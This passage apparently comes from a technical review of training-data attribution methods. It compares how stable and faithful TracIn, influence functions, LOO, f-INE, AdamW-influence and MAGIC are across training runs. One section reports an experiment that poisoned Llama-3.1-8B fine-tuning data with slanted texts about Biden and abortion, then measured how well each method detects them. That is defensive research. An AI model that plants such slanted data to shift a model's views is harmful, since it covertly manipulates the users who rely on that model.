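Nguyen and colleagues treat their gradient dot product as equivalent to TracIn because they average it over the five checkpoints. It seems about as noisy as LOO in their experiments, while Karthikeyan and Søgaard found it far more stable. Both results can be correct, because a ranking can repeat even when each score is mostly noise. Suppose three training images score 1, 2 and 3 in one run and −3, −2 and −1 in another. Their order is identical, but their average scores are −1, 0 and 1, which are small compared with the change of 4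 in each score between runs. Vary and colleagues, who measure noise in attribution scores to see how it affects rankings, remove any amount that a run adds equally to all predictions.

The five late checkpoints also make this a poor test of TracIn over a whole run. By the last epochs, the networks classified about 99% of their training images correctly, but Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from when the loss is still falling.

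Nguyen and colleagues started all of their digit runs from the same weights, which made the results look very stable. They conclude that almost every training digit influenced almost every test digit consistently across batch orders. However, an effect that is consistent with one set of starting weights can still be different with another.

The effect of dataset size is unclear. Nguyen and colleagues describe noise that first grows with the dataset and then declines, but their LOO results show no consistent trend. When the starting weights varied, the mean p-value on the digits was 0.058 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.54 and 0.69 for training sets of 100 to 600 images. For a network trained on all 60,000 digits, the mean p-value was 0.761 across the 1,000 pairs tested.

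More complex models generally had higher p-values. With new batch orders, the mean LOO p-value on the digits was 0.786 for a vision transformer (a larger, pretrained network in which only small added layers were trained) and 0.025 for the two-layer network. The paper also reports 0.370 for a network with three convolutional layers. Its appendix lists that result under new starting weights, where the comparable figure for the two-layer network is 0.331 rather than 0.025, so the extra layer may have made little difference.

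Some pairs had low p-values in every experiment with the small networks, and more did when the starting weights were fixed. The vision transformer had almost no such pairs.

### Problems with the test

The standard error behind these p-values is too small in one respect, because the formula treats all 2,500 model pairings as independent. The 50 models on each side come from only ten runs, with five checkpoints per run, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. The independent information is therefore closer to ten pairs than to 2,500.

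The starting weights shared by the two sides have the opposite effect. Anything they add to the loss on both sides cancels in the average effect, but the variance formula also compares networks with different starting weights, so it still counts this variation as noise.

The results suggest that the standard error was often too large. If no training image had any effect, a correct test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Real effects would lower the mean. Yet the mean for LOO was above 0.5 in 12 of the 18 settings that the paper lists. Because the pairs within a setting share many runs, chance could push one mean above 0.5, but it is less likely to explain all twelve. The test may therefore have missed some real LOO effects.

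Nguyen and colleagues also call an effect dominated by noise when its standard deviation exceeds its mean absolute value. But noise raises the mean absolute value too, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once their signs are removed. If the noise is normally distributed, the ratio of the mean absolute value to the standard deviation has a minimum of 0.8, when the true effect is zero, and reaches 1 when the true effect is only about 0.73 standard deviations. Dividing the absolute value of the mean by the standard deviation avoids most of this problem.

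### Agreement with LOO

No method's mean scores correlated with the mean LOO effects. The influence function, the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine did correlate, positively or negatively, with the effect of one additional training step on the example. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these methods measure the effect of a small, local change to a trained network, whereas LOO measures the effect of a change to the whole of training. Bae and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about influence functions.

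Noise in the mean LOO effects must account for part of the disagreement. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only the pairs whose LOO effects had p-values of at most 0.05, the correlations rose but were still weak. These weak correlations would be stronger evidence that the methods estimate something other than LOO influence if the stable pairs had been identified with a better test.

The influence function and the gradient dot product were better at showing which pairs were noisy, since their standard deviations across runs correlated clearly with those of LOO. Gradient cosine was the exception, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident because it was far more stable than the LOO effects it was supposed to estimate. That criticism applies if the target is expected LOO influence. A score for how one recorded run used an example doesn't need to match the noise in LOO retraining.

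They also gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and used each method to look for them, ranking every image by its influence on itself. The share of mislabeled images near the top of the ranking varied widely between trained networks, so a result from just one network depends partly on luck. Averaging the scores over all 50 sets of weights gives a ranking that depends less on luck.

### f-INE

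*f-INE* (2025, revised 2026) makes the variation between runs part of the definition of influence. To show that existing scores are inconsistent, the researchers trained a small network on MNIST twice, using the same data order except that the first two images of 1s were swapped in the second run. According to the *f-INE* conference poster, the score for one of these images fell from 9.86 to 3.87 with TracIn, from 8.65 to 3.42 with the influence function, and from 6.04 to 3.52 with TRAK. The f-INE score fell only from 2.76 to 2.44.

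That result covers one image in two runs. In a broader test, the researchers repeated training with several seeds and compared the sets of examples that each method selected. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average similarity was 0.567 for influence functions, 0.564 for TracIn, 0.736 for TRAK and 0.938 for f-INE.

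These figures seem to contradict the high correlations for checkpoint TracIn in the 2021 study, but most of the difference comes from the choice of measure. If two equally large sets share a fraction $p$ of their members, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Checkpoint TracIn's overlap of 55.8% with new starting weights is equal to a Jaccard similarity of 0.39, and its overlap of 78.6% with a new data order is equal to 0.65. The Jaccard similarity of 0.564 corresponds to an overlap of 72%, between those two overlaps. Both papers describe TracIn as unstable, and their measurements of its top-scoring examples are similar. An exact comparison would require sets of the same relative size, because larger sets overlap more by chance. The expected Jaccard similarity of two random sets is about 0.05 if each contains 10% of the data, and about 0.33 if each contains half.

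*f-INE* compares whole distributions of results, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, because averages can hide differences that matter to a developer. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will retrain once should remove the first example, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second. The paper therefore defines f-influence by how easily an observer could tell which distribution a result came from.

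An observer who uses a threshold can make two errors: taking a run with the example for one without it, at a rate of $\alpha$, or the reverse, at a rate of $\beta$. Lowering one rate generally raises the other. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, a single number describes the whole trade-off:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Error rates of 5% and 20% give a $\mu$ of about 2.5. In this case, $\mu$ is the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation between runs. Unlike the mean or the Wasserstein distance, $\mu$ doubles if training noise halves and nothing else changes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the combined effect of many small training steps approaches this normal form, and it therefore ranks examples by $\mu$ alone.

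### How f-INE avoids retraining

Estimating $\mu$ from retrained models would take as many runs as LOO. The f-INE algorithm uses checkpoints from one run instead:

1. At each checkpoint, take a random batch and add the example. Take another random batch without it.
2. For each batch, calculate the average dot product between the training gradients and the test gradient, as in TracIn.
3. Train a second network and subtract its dot products, to remove trends that any run would show.
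4. Collect the results from all checkpoints into two lists, one with the example and one without.
5. Calculate $\mu$ for every possible threshold between the lists, and keep the value furthest from zero.

The lists therefore contain results from different points in training rather than from different runs, so the algorithm doesn't measure the training noise that appears in the definition. It relies on successive checkpoints behaving like independent draws, but the subtraction in step 3 can make them only partly independent.

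An estimated score can be far from the quantity it is defined to measure. One poisoned text in the language-model experiment had a score of 2.64. Taken literally, that score means an observer could tell from a single result, with 91% accuracy, whether the text was in the training data. This is implausible for one of 50 texts with the same slant. The score may still be useful for ranking, but it does not measure how distinguishable retrained models would be.

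The calculation could also give high scores to examples with no effect. Choosing the most extreme threshold picks up chance differences in the tails of the lists. With 100 checkpoints, if six values in one list and two in the other exceed a threshold, the magnitude of $\mu$ is already about 0.5. Step 3 of the published algorithm also subtracts the same figure from both lists, even though it comes from the batch that includes the example. Chance features of that batch can then cancel in one list but not the other, leaving the lists with different spreads.

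### Comparison with LESS

The main test of f-INE used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on LIMA, a small set of instructions and answers, after adding 50 texts with a negative slant about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. The added texts made the model's answers on both subjects more negative. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds and saved 100 checkpoints per run.

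One experiment compared f-INE with LESS, an adaptation of TracIn for language models that averages the cosine similarity between gradients over checkpoints. The measure of instability was the standard deviation of each training text's three scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over all the texts, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

Comparing two different scores by this ratio is risky because the ratio depends on how far the scores lie from zero. Scores of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 have a ratio of 2. Adding 1 to every score of every text reduces the ratio to about 0.02 without changing any ranking. LESS scores are average cosines, which can be close to zero, while f-INE keeps the most extreme $\mu$ it finds, so its scores tend to be away from zero. This difference may explain some of the 64%. For the language model, rank correlation or top-set overlap between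 seeds would be a fairer comparison.

The experiment also used only three seeds, and a standard deviation estimated from three values has a standard error of about half its size. Averaging over many texts reduces this error less than it would if the scores were independent, because they all come from the same three runs and one unusual run would affect many of them at once. The experiment supports the claim that f-INE varied less than LESS in these runs, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much less.

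f-INE was more useful than LESS for finding the poisoned texts. The top 20% of its ranking contained more than 60% of the Biden texts, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. The researchers attribute the advantage to rare checkpoints at which a text has an unusually strong effect. The text with a score of 2.64 was a short story about Biden's childhood that turns faintly critical. Its LESS score was 0.04, because its average similarity hardly differed from that of other texts. Using 60 or 80 checkpoints instead of 100 made f-INE less useful, as expected if it depends on rare events.

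The greater consistency gave almost no benefit in finding mislabeled images. The researchers gave wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST images and ranked each image by its influence on itself. On average, f-INE found 0.05% more of the wrong labels than TracIn, 3.83% more than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK. It also did about as well as TracIn on CIFAR-10.

Random label errors are also a favorable test for TracIn. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) reports that an image's TracIn influence on itself identified such errors well when more than 10% of labels were wrong. Neither this score nor three others built on TracIn could find anomalies, such as pictures of clothing in a set of digits. Good results on wrong labels are therefore weak evidence of how well TracIn finds other kinds of bad data.

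### Evidence from 2026 on larger models

Repeating the 2021 comparison on a large language model, with LOO included, would take thousands of retrainings. Recent experiments address parts of it.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines tabular foundation models, which learn from large numbers of artificial tables to make predictions about new ones. It measures how well the scores of individual training tasks repeat across seeds and checkpoints, with higher values meaning greater stability. Influence functions scored 0.85, TracIn 0.80, TRAK 0.78 and a measure of representation similarity 0.70. Influence functions were therefore slightly more stable than TracIn in this study, although their scores hardly repeated on the small digit task. Their low stability in 2021 may be partly due to the exact Hessian and its sensitivity to damping.

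Grouping the training tasks by the process that generated them raised the stability of every method, to 0.91 for influence functions and 0.84 for TracIn. Tasks from the same process can substitute for one another, so their ranking may change between runs while the process's total influence changes less. *From Behavior to Provenance* also notes that two methods can each be stable and still disagree about which tasks mattered.

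*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranks training texts by their influence on particular internal components of language models and reports that the rankings stay highly consistent across seeds. The paper describes this as a check for incidental randomness in its pipeline. If the language model stays the same across seeds, this is a much weaker test than one that retrains the model for each seed.

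Results are less encouraging in online reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tests whether influence scores can separate a model's relevant attempts at a task from its other attempts, using three training runs with identical settings. A score based on the direction of gradients and one based only on their length each beat chance in two of the three runs, but not the same two. The strength of the behavior under study also varied, measuring 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 in the three runs.

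The results varied with the generated text as well as the saved weights, so repeating only the training would miss some of the noise. For one checkpoint, the direction score separated the attempts correctly 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the researchers generated new text from the same checkpoint, the figure fell to 53%, which they could not distinguish from chance.

The wording of the evaluation examples is another source of noise. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) tests this by rewriting validation examples in five ways, selecting training data for each version with LESS and with TracIn, and calculating the Jaccard similarity between each method's selections. Because the questions and answers keep their meaning, any change in the selection comes from irrelevant wording or layout.

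Results can vary widely between training runs even when the selected data stays the same. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) retrained language models three times on each of four fixed selections of data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one selection gave scores of 66.1%, 66.6% and 57.7%. The pooled standard deviation between seeds across the four selections was 4.25 percentage points. With that much noise, two selection methods would need about 36 training runs each for a 2-point difference between them to equal two standard errors.

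## Tests of trajectory-based estimates against removal within one recorded run

A score that repeats across seeds can still be wrong. Representer point selection, for example, gave very repeatable scores but missed the poisoned letters. To check accuracy, researchers must compare the scores with measured effects, and measuring those by retraining takes a great many runs. Checking trajectory-based scores takes much less computation, because a researcher can replay the recorded run and measure trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) directly.

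### The replay test

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used TSLOO to test two estimators. They recorded a training run, picked 50 or 200 training examples at random, and replayed the run once for each example, leaving that example out of one update. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured changes in test loss.

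The recorded run and its replay without the example share every random choice, so one replay per example is enough. By contrast, testing estimates of expected influence on CIFAR-10 could take about 183,000 runs per example. Rounding in the graphics processor can still add noise to a replay, but Deng and colleagues found this noise to be relatively small, so most of the disagreement between the estimate and the replay is the method's error.

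The effect of removing an example can be hard to predict even when the randomness is fixed. Leaving an example out of an early update can send the run toward a different minimum of the loss. The replay measures the result exactly, but no simple formula would have predicted it. Low agreement between the estimate and the replay can therefore mean either that the formula is poor or that the run is too sensitive for any formula of this kind.

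Deng and colleagues sort the errors by source. Config-level errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that ran. The optimizer often causes them, but the batches and learning rates seldom do, because they are in the record of the run. Algorithm-level errors come from approximations, mainly the assumption that each update responds in proportion to a small disturbance. System-level errors, such as rounding, affect the replays as well as the estimates.

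### Why the optimizer matters

The baseline in these tests is the estimate that Wang and colleagues derived for plain gradient descent (SGD). Most large models train with AdamW instead, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the batch gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\kappa)\,\theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c}$$

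The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, $\kappa$ sets the weight decay, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, weights with small gradients change by about as much as weights with large gradients.

At the first update, $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so AdamW without weight decay moves each weight by almost exactly $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If the batch gradient for one weight is 0.5 and an example contributes 0.1 to it, removing the example lowers the gradient to 0.4 and the step stays the same. The SGD formula gives a change of $0.1\eta$. If the batch gradient is 0.05, removing the same example turns it into −0.05. The weight then moves the other way, which is a change of $2\eta$, but the SGD formula still gives $0.1\eta$.

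The removal also changes both running averages, which affects later steps. The direct change to $m$ halves about every seven updates when $\beta_1 = 0.9$, and the change to $v$ halves about every 700 when $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

AdamW-influence, the estimator that Deng and colleagues propose, therefore follows three gaps between the altered run and the original one: $\delta$ in the weights, $\delta^m$ in the average gradient and $\delta^v$ in the average squared gradient. At the update that loses the example, the removal changes the gradient, which opens all three gaps. After that, both runs use the same batches, so their gradients differ only by about $H_t\delta_t$, and the gaps develop as

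$$\delta^m_t = \beta_1\delta^m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)H_t\delta_t \qquad\qquad \delta^v_t = \beta_2\delta^v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot H_t\delta_t$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\kappa)\,\delta_t - \eta_t\big(D_t\hat\delta^m_t - S_t\hat\delta^v_t\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies weight by weight, and $D_t$ and $S_t$ describe how strongly the AdamW step responds to each running average. Without the running averages and weight decay, this reduces to the rule for plain gradient descent.

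Like data value embedding, the method scores every training example in one backward pass through the recorded run, but it needs about three times the computation and working memory. Random projection no longer works to save space, because it would mix weights that AdamW scales separately. For larger models, the method instead keeps a random selection of the weights, and for the language models it averages the scores over ten such selections.

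AdamW-influence is still a linear approximation. In the one-weight case, it correctly estimates no immediate change when the batch gradient is 0.5. It wrongly estimates no change when the gradient is 0.05, where the true change is $2\eta$, because the slope at that point doesn't reflect the gradient's change of sign.

### Results in four settings

Deng and colleagues trained two small networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits for one epoch. They also trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on 512 instructions. The table shows the estimates' rank correlation with the replays at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

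| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row. When the researchers trained the digit networks with plain gradient descent, the SGD formula did better, scoring 0.707 against 0.047 for the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.001. The advantage therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer. Percentage gains exaggerate the advantage where both scores are poor. The largest gain, 500%, is a rise from 0.015 to 0.090.

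The high correlations on the digits come from networks that had barely trained. With 4,992 images in batches of 64, each run had 78 updates. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less per update, so at a learning rate of 0.00001, no weight could move much more than 0.0008. Starting weights in a layer with 784 inputs commonly range up to about 0.036. At a learning rate of 0.001, where the network could learn much more, the correlation was only 0.205.

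The GPT-2 results are more useful because fine-tuning normally uses low learning rates. But those runs were short, with 48 updates going by the paper's settings. With longer text blocks and the highest learning rate, doubling the number of blocks from 512 to 1,024 also doubled the number of updates, and the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327.

Lowering the learning rate didn't remove all the error. At a rate of 0.000001, the fully connected network reached 0.948, but the convolutional network stayed at 0.767. The linear approximation should be very accurate at that rate, so the remaining error must have another cause. One possible cause is the random selection of weights, which the researchers used for the convolutional network.

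### How the error builds up

Let $e_t$ be the difference between the true gap in the weights and the estimated one. At each update, the linear approximation adds a new error $r_t$, and the update also carries the old error forward:

$$e_{t+1} = (I-A_t)\,e_t - r_t$$

Here $A_t$ describes how the AdamW step responds to a change in the weights. A higher learning rate makes every $r_t$ larger, and a longer remaining run adds more of them. For weight $i$, the new error is of the order of

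$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{(H_t\delta_t)_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

Both terms contain the square of the gap, so an example that disturbs the run twice as much produces about four times the error at each step. The most influential examples can therefore have the least accurate scores.

Adding up these terms along the original run gives a warning signal that needs no replays. In both digit networks, the signal had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the estimated weights. Some of that agreement probably comes from timing, since examples near the end of the run have small errors. The signal can show which scores to distrust but can't correct them, because it indicates the size of the error, not its direction.

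The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on timing. Among examples from the same batch, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the replays near the end of the run, even at a learning rate of 0.001. An estimate that is unreliable over a whole run can therefore be accurate over its last few steps.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Deng and colleagues used this to choose training data during training. At each update, their procedure scores a set of candidate examples by their estimated effect on a validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. They tried four values of $K$ with the fully connected digit network. The best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the largest value tried, the best $K$ at the lowest rate may be larger.

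An offline version of this selection method scores all the examples in one complete run, then trains a new model on the best-scoring ones. When Llama was fine-tuned on half of the candidate instructions, online AdamW-influence gave a perplexity of 1.886 on a question-answering test, compared with 2.029 for the online SGD formula, 1.957 for offline AdamW-influence and 2.152 for offline TracIn. When 80% of the candidates were kept, the online and offline versions of AdamW-influence gave nearly equal perplexities of 1.933 and 1.939.

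Deng and colleagues attribute the weaker offline results to the longer horizon. The results could also be weaker because offline selection depends on scores from one run remaining valid in another, while online selection uses each score in the run that produced it.

### Exact differentiation with MAGIC

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, removes most of the approximations. It gives each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss throughout training, normally 1. With the starting weights, batch order and all other randomness fixed, the final test loss is a definite function $f(w)$. MAGIC calculates its exact derivatives and predicts the effect of removing a set of examples $S$ as

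$$f(\text{without } S) - f(\text{all data}) \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The derivatives account for the real optimizer and the full Hessian. The main remaining approximation is treating the effect of reducing an example's weight from 1 to 0 as linear. Unlike the TSLOO estimates, the prediction covers every use of an example during the run.

Like other unrolling methods, MAGIC works backward through every update. To save storage, it uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that keeps a few of the model's states at a time and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, scoring the whole training set for one test example takes three to five times as long as training the model.

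Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), but removed only a small share of the data and kept the randomness fixed when retraining. With a random 1% removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because its linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes.

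*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat lower scores for MAGIC on CIFAR-10. Over ten seeds, each with its own retrained models, MAGIC averaged 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. On a language model fine-tuned on 2,048 blocks of children's stories, it scored above 0.99 at both removal levels.

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation for many test examples, since MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can handle any weighted sum of test losses, and their method estimates the separate scores from a limited number of such sums. This made the estimates much less accurate. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using 100 passes instead of 500 halved the LDS to 0.454.

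The comparison with existing methods is slightly uneven because TRAK and EK-FAC, the baselines Ilyas and Engstrom used, estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average, while the test measured the behavior of one particular run. Even a perfect estimate of the average could not predict what was peculiar to that run. Part of the difference between 0.25 and 0.96 therefore comes from testing the baselines on a quantity they do not estimate.

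### When a run is too sensitive

A derivative accurately predicts the effect of removing an example only if training responds smoothly to the data. Doubling a small reduction in an example's weight, for instance, should roughly double the change in test loss. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and that finding a smooth variant can take work. One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point. This skips the early period in which Kwok and colleagues found networks most sensitive, but MAGIC's estimates then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those updates.

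Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that even exact differentiation fails over a long run. They trained language models from scratch on web text and four families of synthetic arithmetic, and tested whether the models could add and then multiply, an order absent from the training data. In a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each update that MAGIC worked back through. Over 30,518 updates, growth of 0.45% per update multiplies a number by more than $10^{59}$. The single-precision format common in training holds numbers only up to about $3\times10^{38}$, and 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite.

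Limiting the size of the derivative kept every score finite but didn't make the scores accurate. The LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each value came from only 12 retrained subsets and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test rules out near-perfect accuracy but not a moderate correlation.

The estimates were much better over short stretches of training. In the smaller model, windows of 25 updates with large batches had an LDS of 0.97–0.99. With half that batch size, windows of 100 updates scored between 0.57 and 0.94, one of 200 scored 0.28, and one of 400 scored −0.08. A model with 152 million weights had a median LDS of about 0.99 in three of four windows of 100 updates, and 0.86 in the fourth, when it had just begun to solve the test problems. Gradient dot products from a single checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21 in six windows across the two models, so following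 the updates greatly improved the predictions even over short stretches.

### Which effect matters

The case for measuring the run-specific effect is that people use the model from a single run, not the average of all the models that could have been trained. A company may train a large language model only once. Averaging over data orders would also discard the effect of an example's position in the run, which Wang and colleagues consider important for models that see each example only once.

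The argument for using expected influence is that decisions about data usually apply to models that have not been trained yet. An example may have done harm in the recorded run only because it came near the end of training, and it may come early in the next run. Effects specific to the recorded run are therefore noise to someone choosing data for the next one.

People who have only a finished model can't calculate either effect directly. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how sensitive that model is to each example. The method trains the model further with and without the example, averages over the randomness of this training, and compares the results. Estimates based on gradient similarity could match the measured sensitivity well at first but became less accurate as the further training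 continued. Influence functions stayed accurate for longer but never matched the best accuracy of the gradient-similarity estimates.

Such effects can differ even without training noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fitted a logistic regression, which has none, to pictures of clothing. They ranked training examples by how much one additional step on each would change a test loss, then by the influence-function response, which assumes that training continues to a new minimum. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

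### From one run to the next

A method can pass the replay test perfectly and still be useless for predicting the next run, because the exact effects may differ between runs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the exact effects in two runs. By the same reasoning as for noisy scores, the average of exact scores from $R$ runs has a correlation with expected influence of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\rho}{1+(R-1)\rho}}$$

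| Correlation between runs, $\rho$ | Correlation of one run's scores with expected influence | Runs to average for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | about 4 |
| 0.09 | 0.30 | about 43 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | about 420 |

The replay test doesn't measure $\rho$. Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about $\rho$, and that evidence is discouraging. They scored the same blocks of text in short windows that differed in batch size, optimizer or damping. Correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and from 0 to 0.08 for runs with different seeds. The top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

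These blocks may be an especially hard case. Two blocks of random arithmetic from the same family are nearly interchangeable, so their expected effects may hardly differ. Even a perfect method would then rank them mostly by luck. In a dataset with mislabeled or unusual examples, expected effects differ more, and more of the ranking could carry over to other runs.

Broader patterns did repeat across runs. Two families (step-by-step worked examples and single arithmetic facts) made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks. This pattern could repeat even if every individual score were due to chance, because it requires only that these families have large effects in either direction, so it doesn't show whether removing a family would help.

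Lee and colleagues tested that separately by deleting one family at a time and continuing training with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after the removal of equally many random blocks. Without arithmetic facts, it solved 126. Yet these two families supplied more than half of the "most harmful" blocks while the model was learning the skill. A developer who removed those blocks before the next run would mostly be deleting the kinds of text the model needed most. (The worked examples had an additional advantage, since they were the only family in the same format as the test.)

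Averaging over runs gives better results where it is practical, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues found with unrolled estimates on the concrete data. Averaging would work poorly for a run as unstable as the full run in *MathaMAGICal*, because a few enormous derivatives would dominate the average. SOURCE scores from a single run could predict the average outputs of models trained on random halves of the data, so some information about large groups carries over to other runs without averaging.

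Replaying the same removals in several runs with different seeds would measure $\rho$ without relying on an estimator. To test a practical use, researchers could use the scores from one run to choose examples, delete those examples, and train new models with new seeds. They should compare the results with those from deleting random examples of the same category, because otherwise a score that only identifies the right category would appear to identify the right examples. Repeating the test with scores averaged over 5 or 20 runs would show how much averaging helps.

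Deng and colleagues may already have most of the data for the first of these tests. They repeated each setting five or ten times to calculate error bars. If they replayed the removal of the same examples in every repetition, they can estimate $\rho$ by correlating the measured effects across runs.
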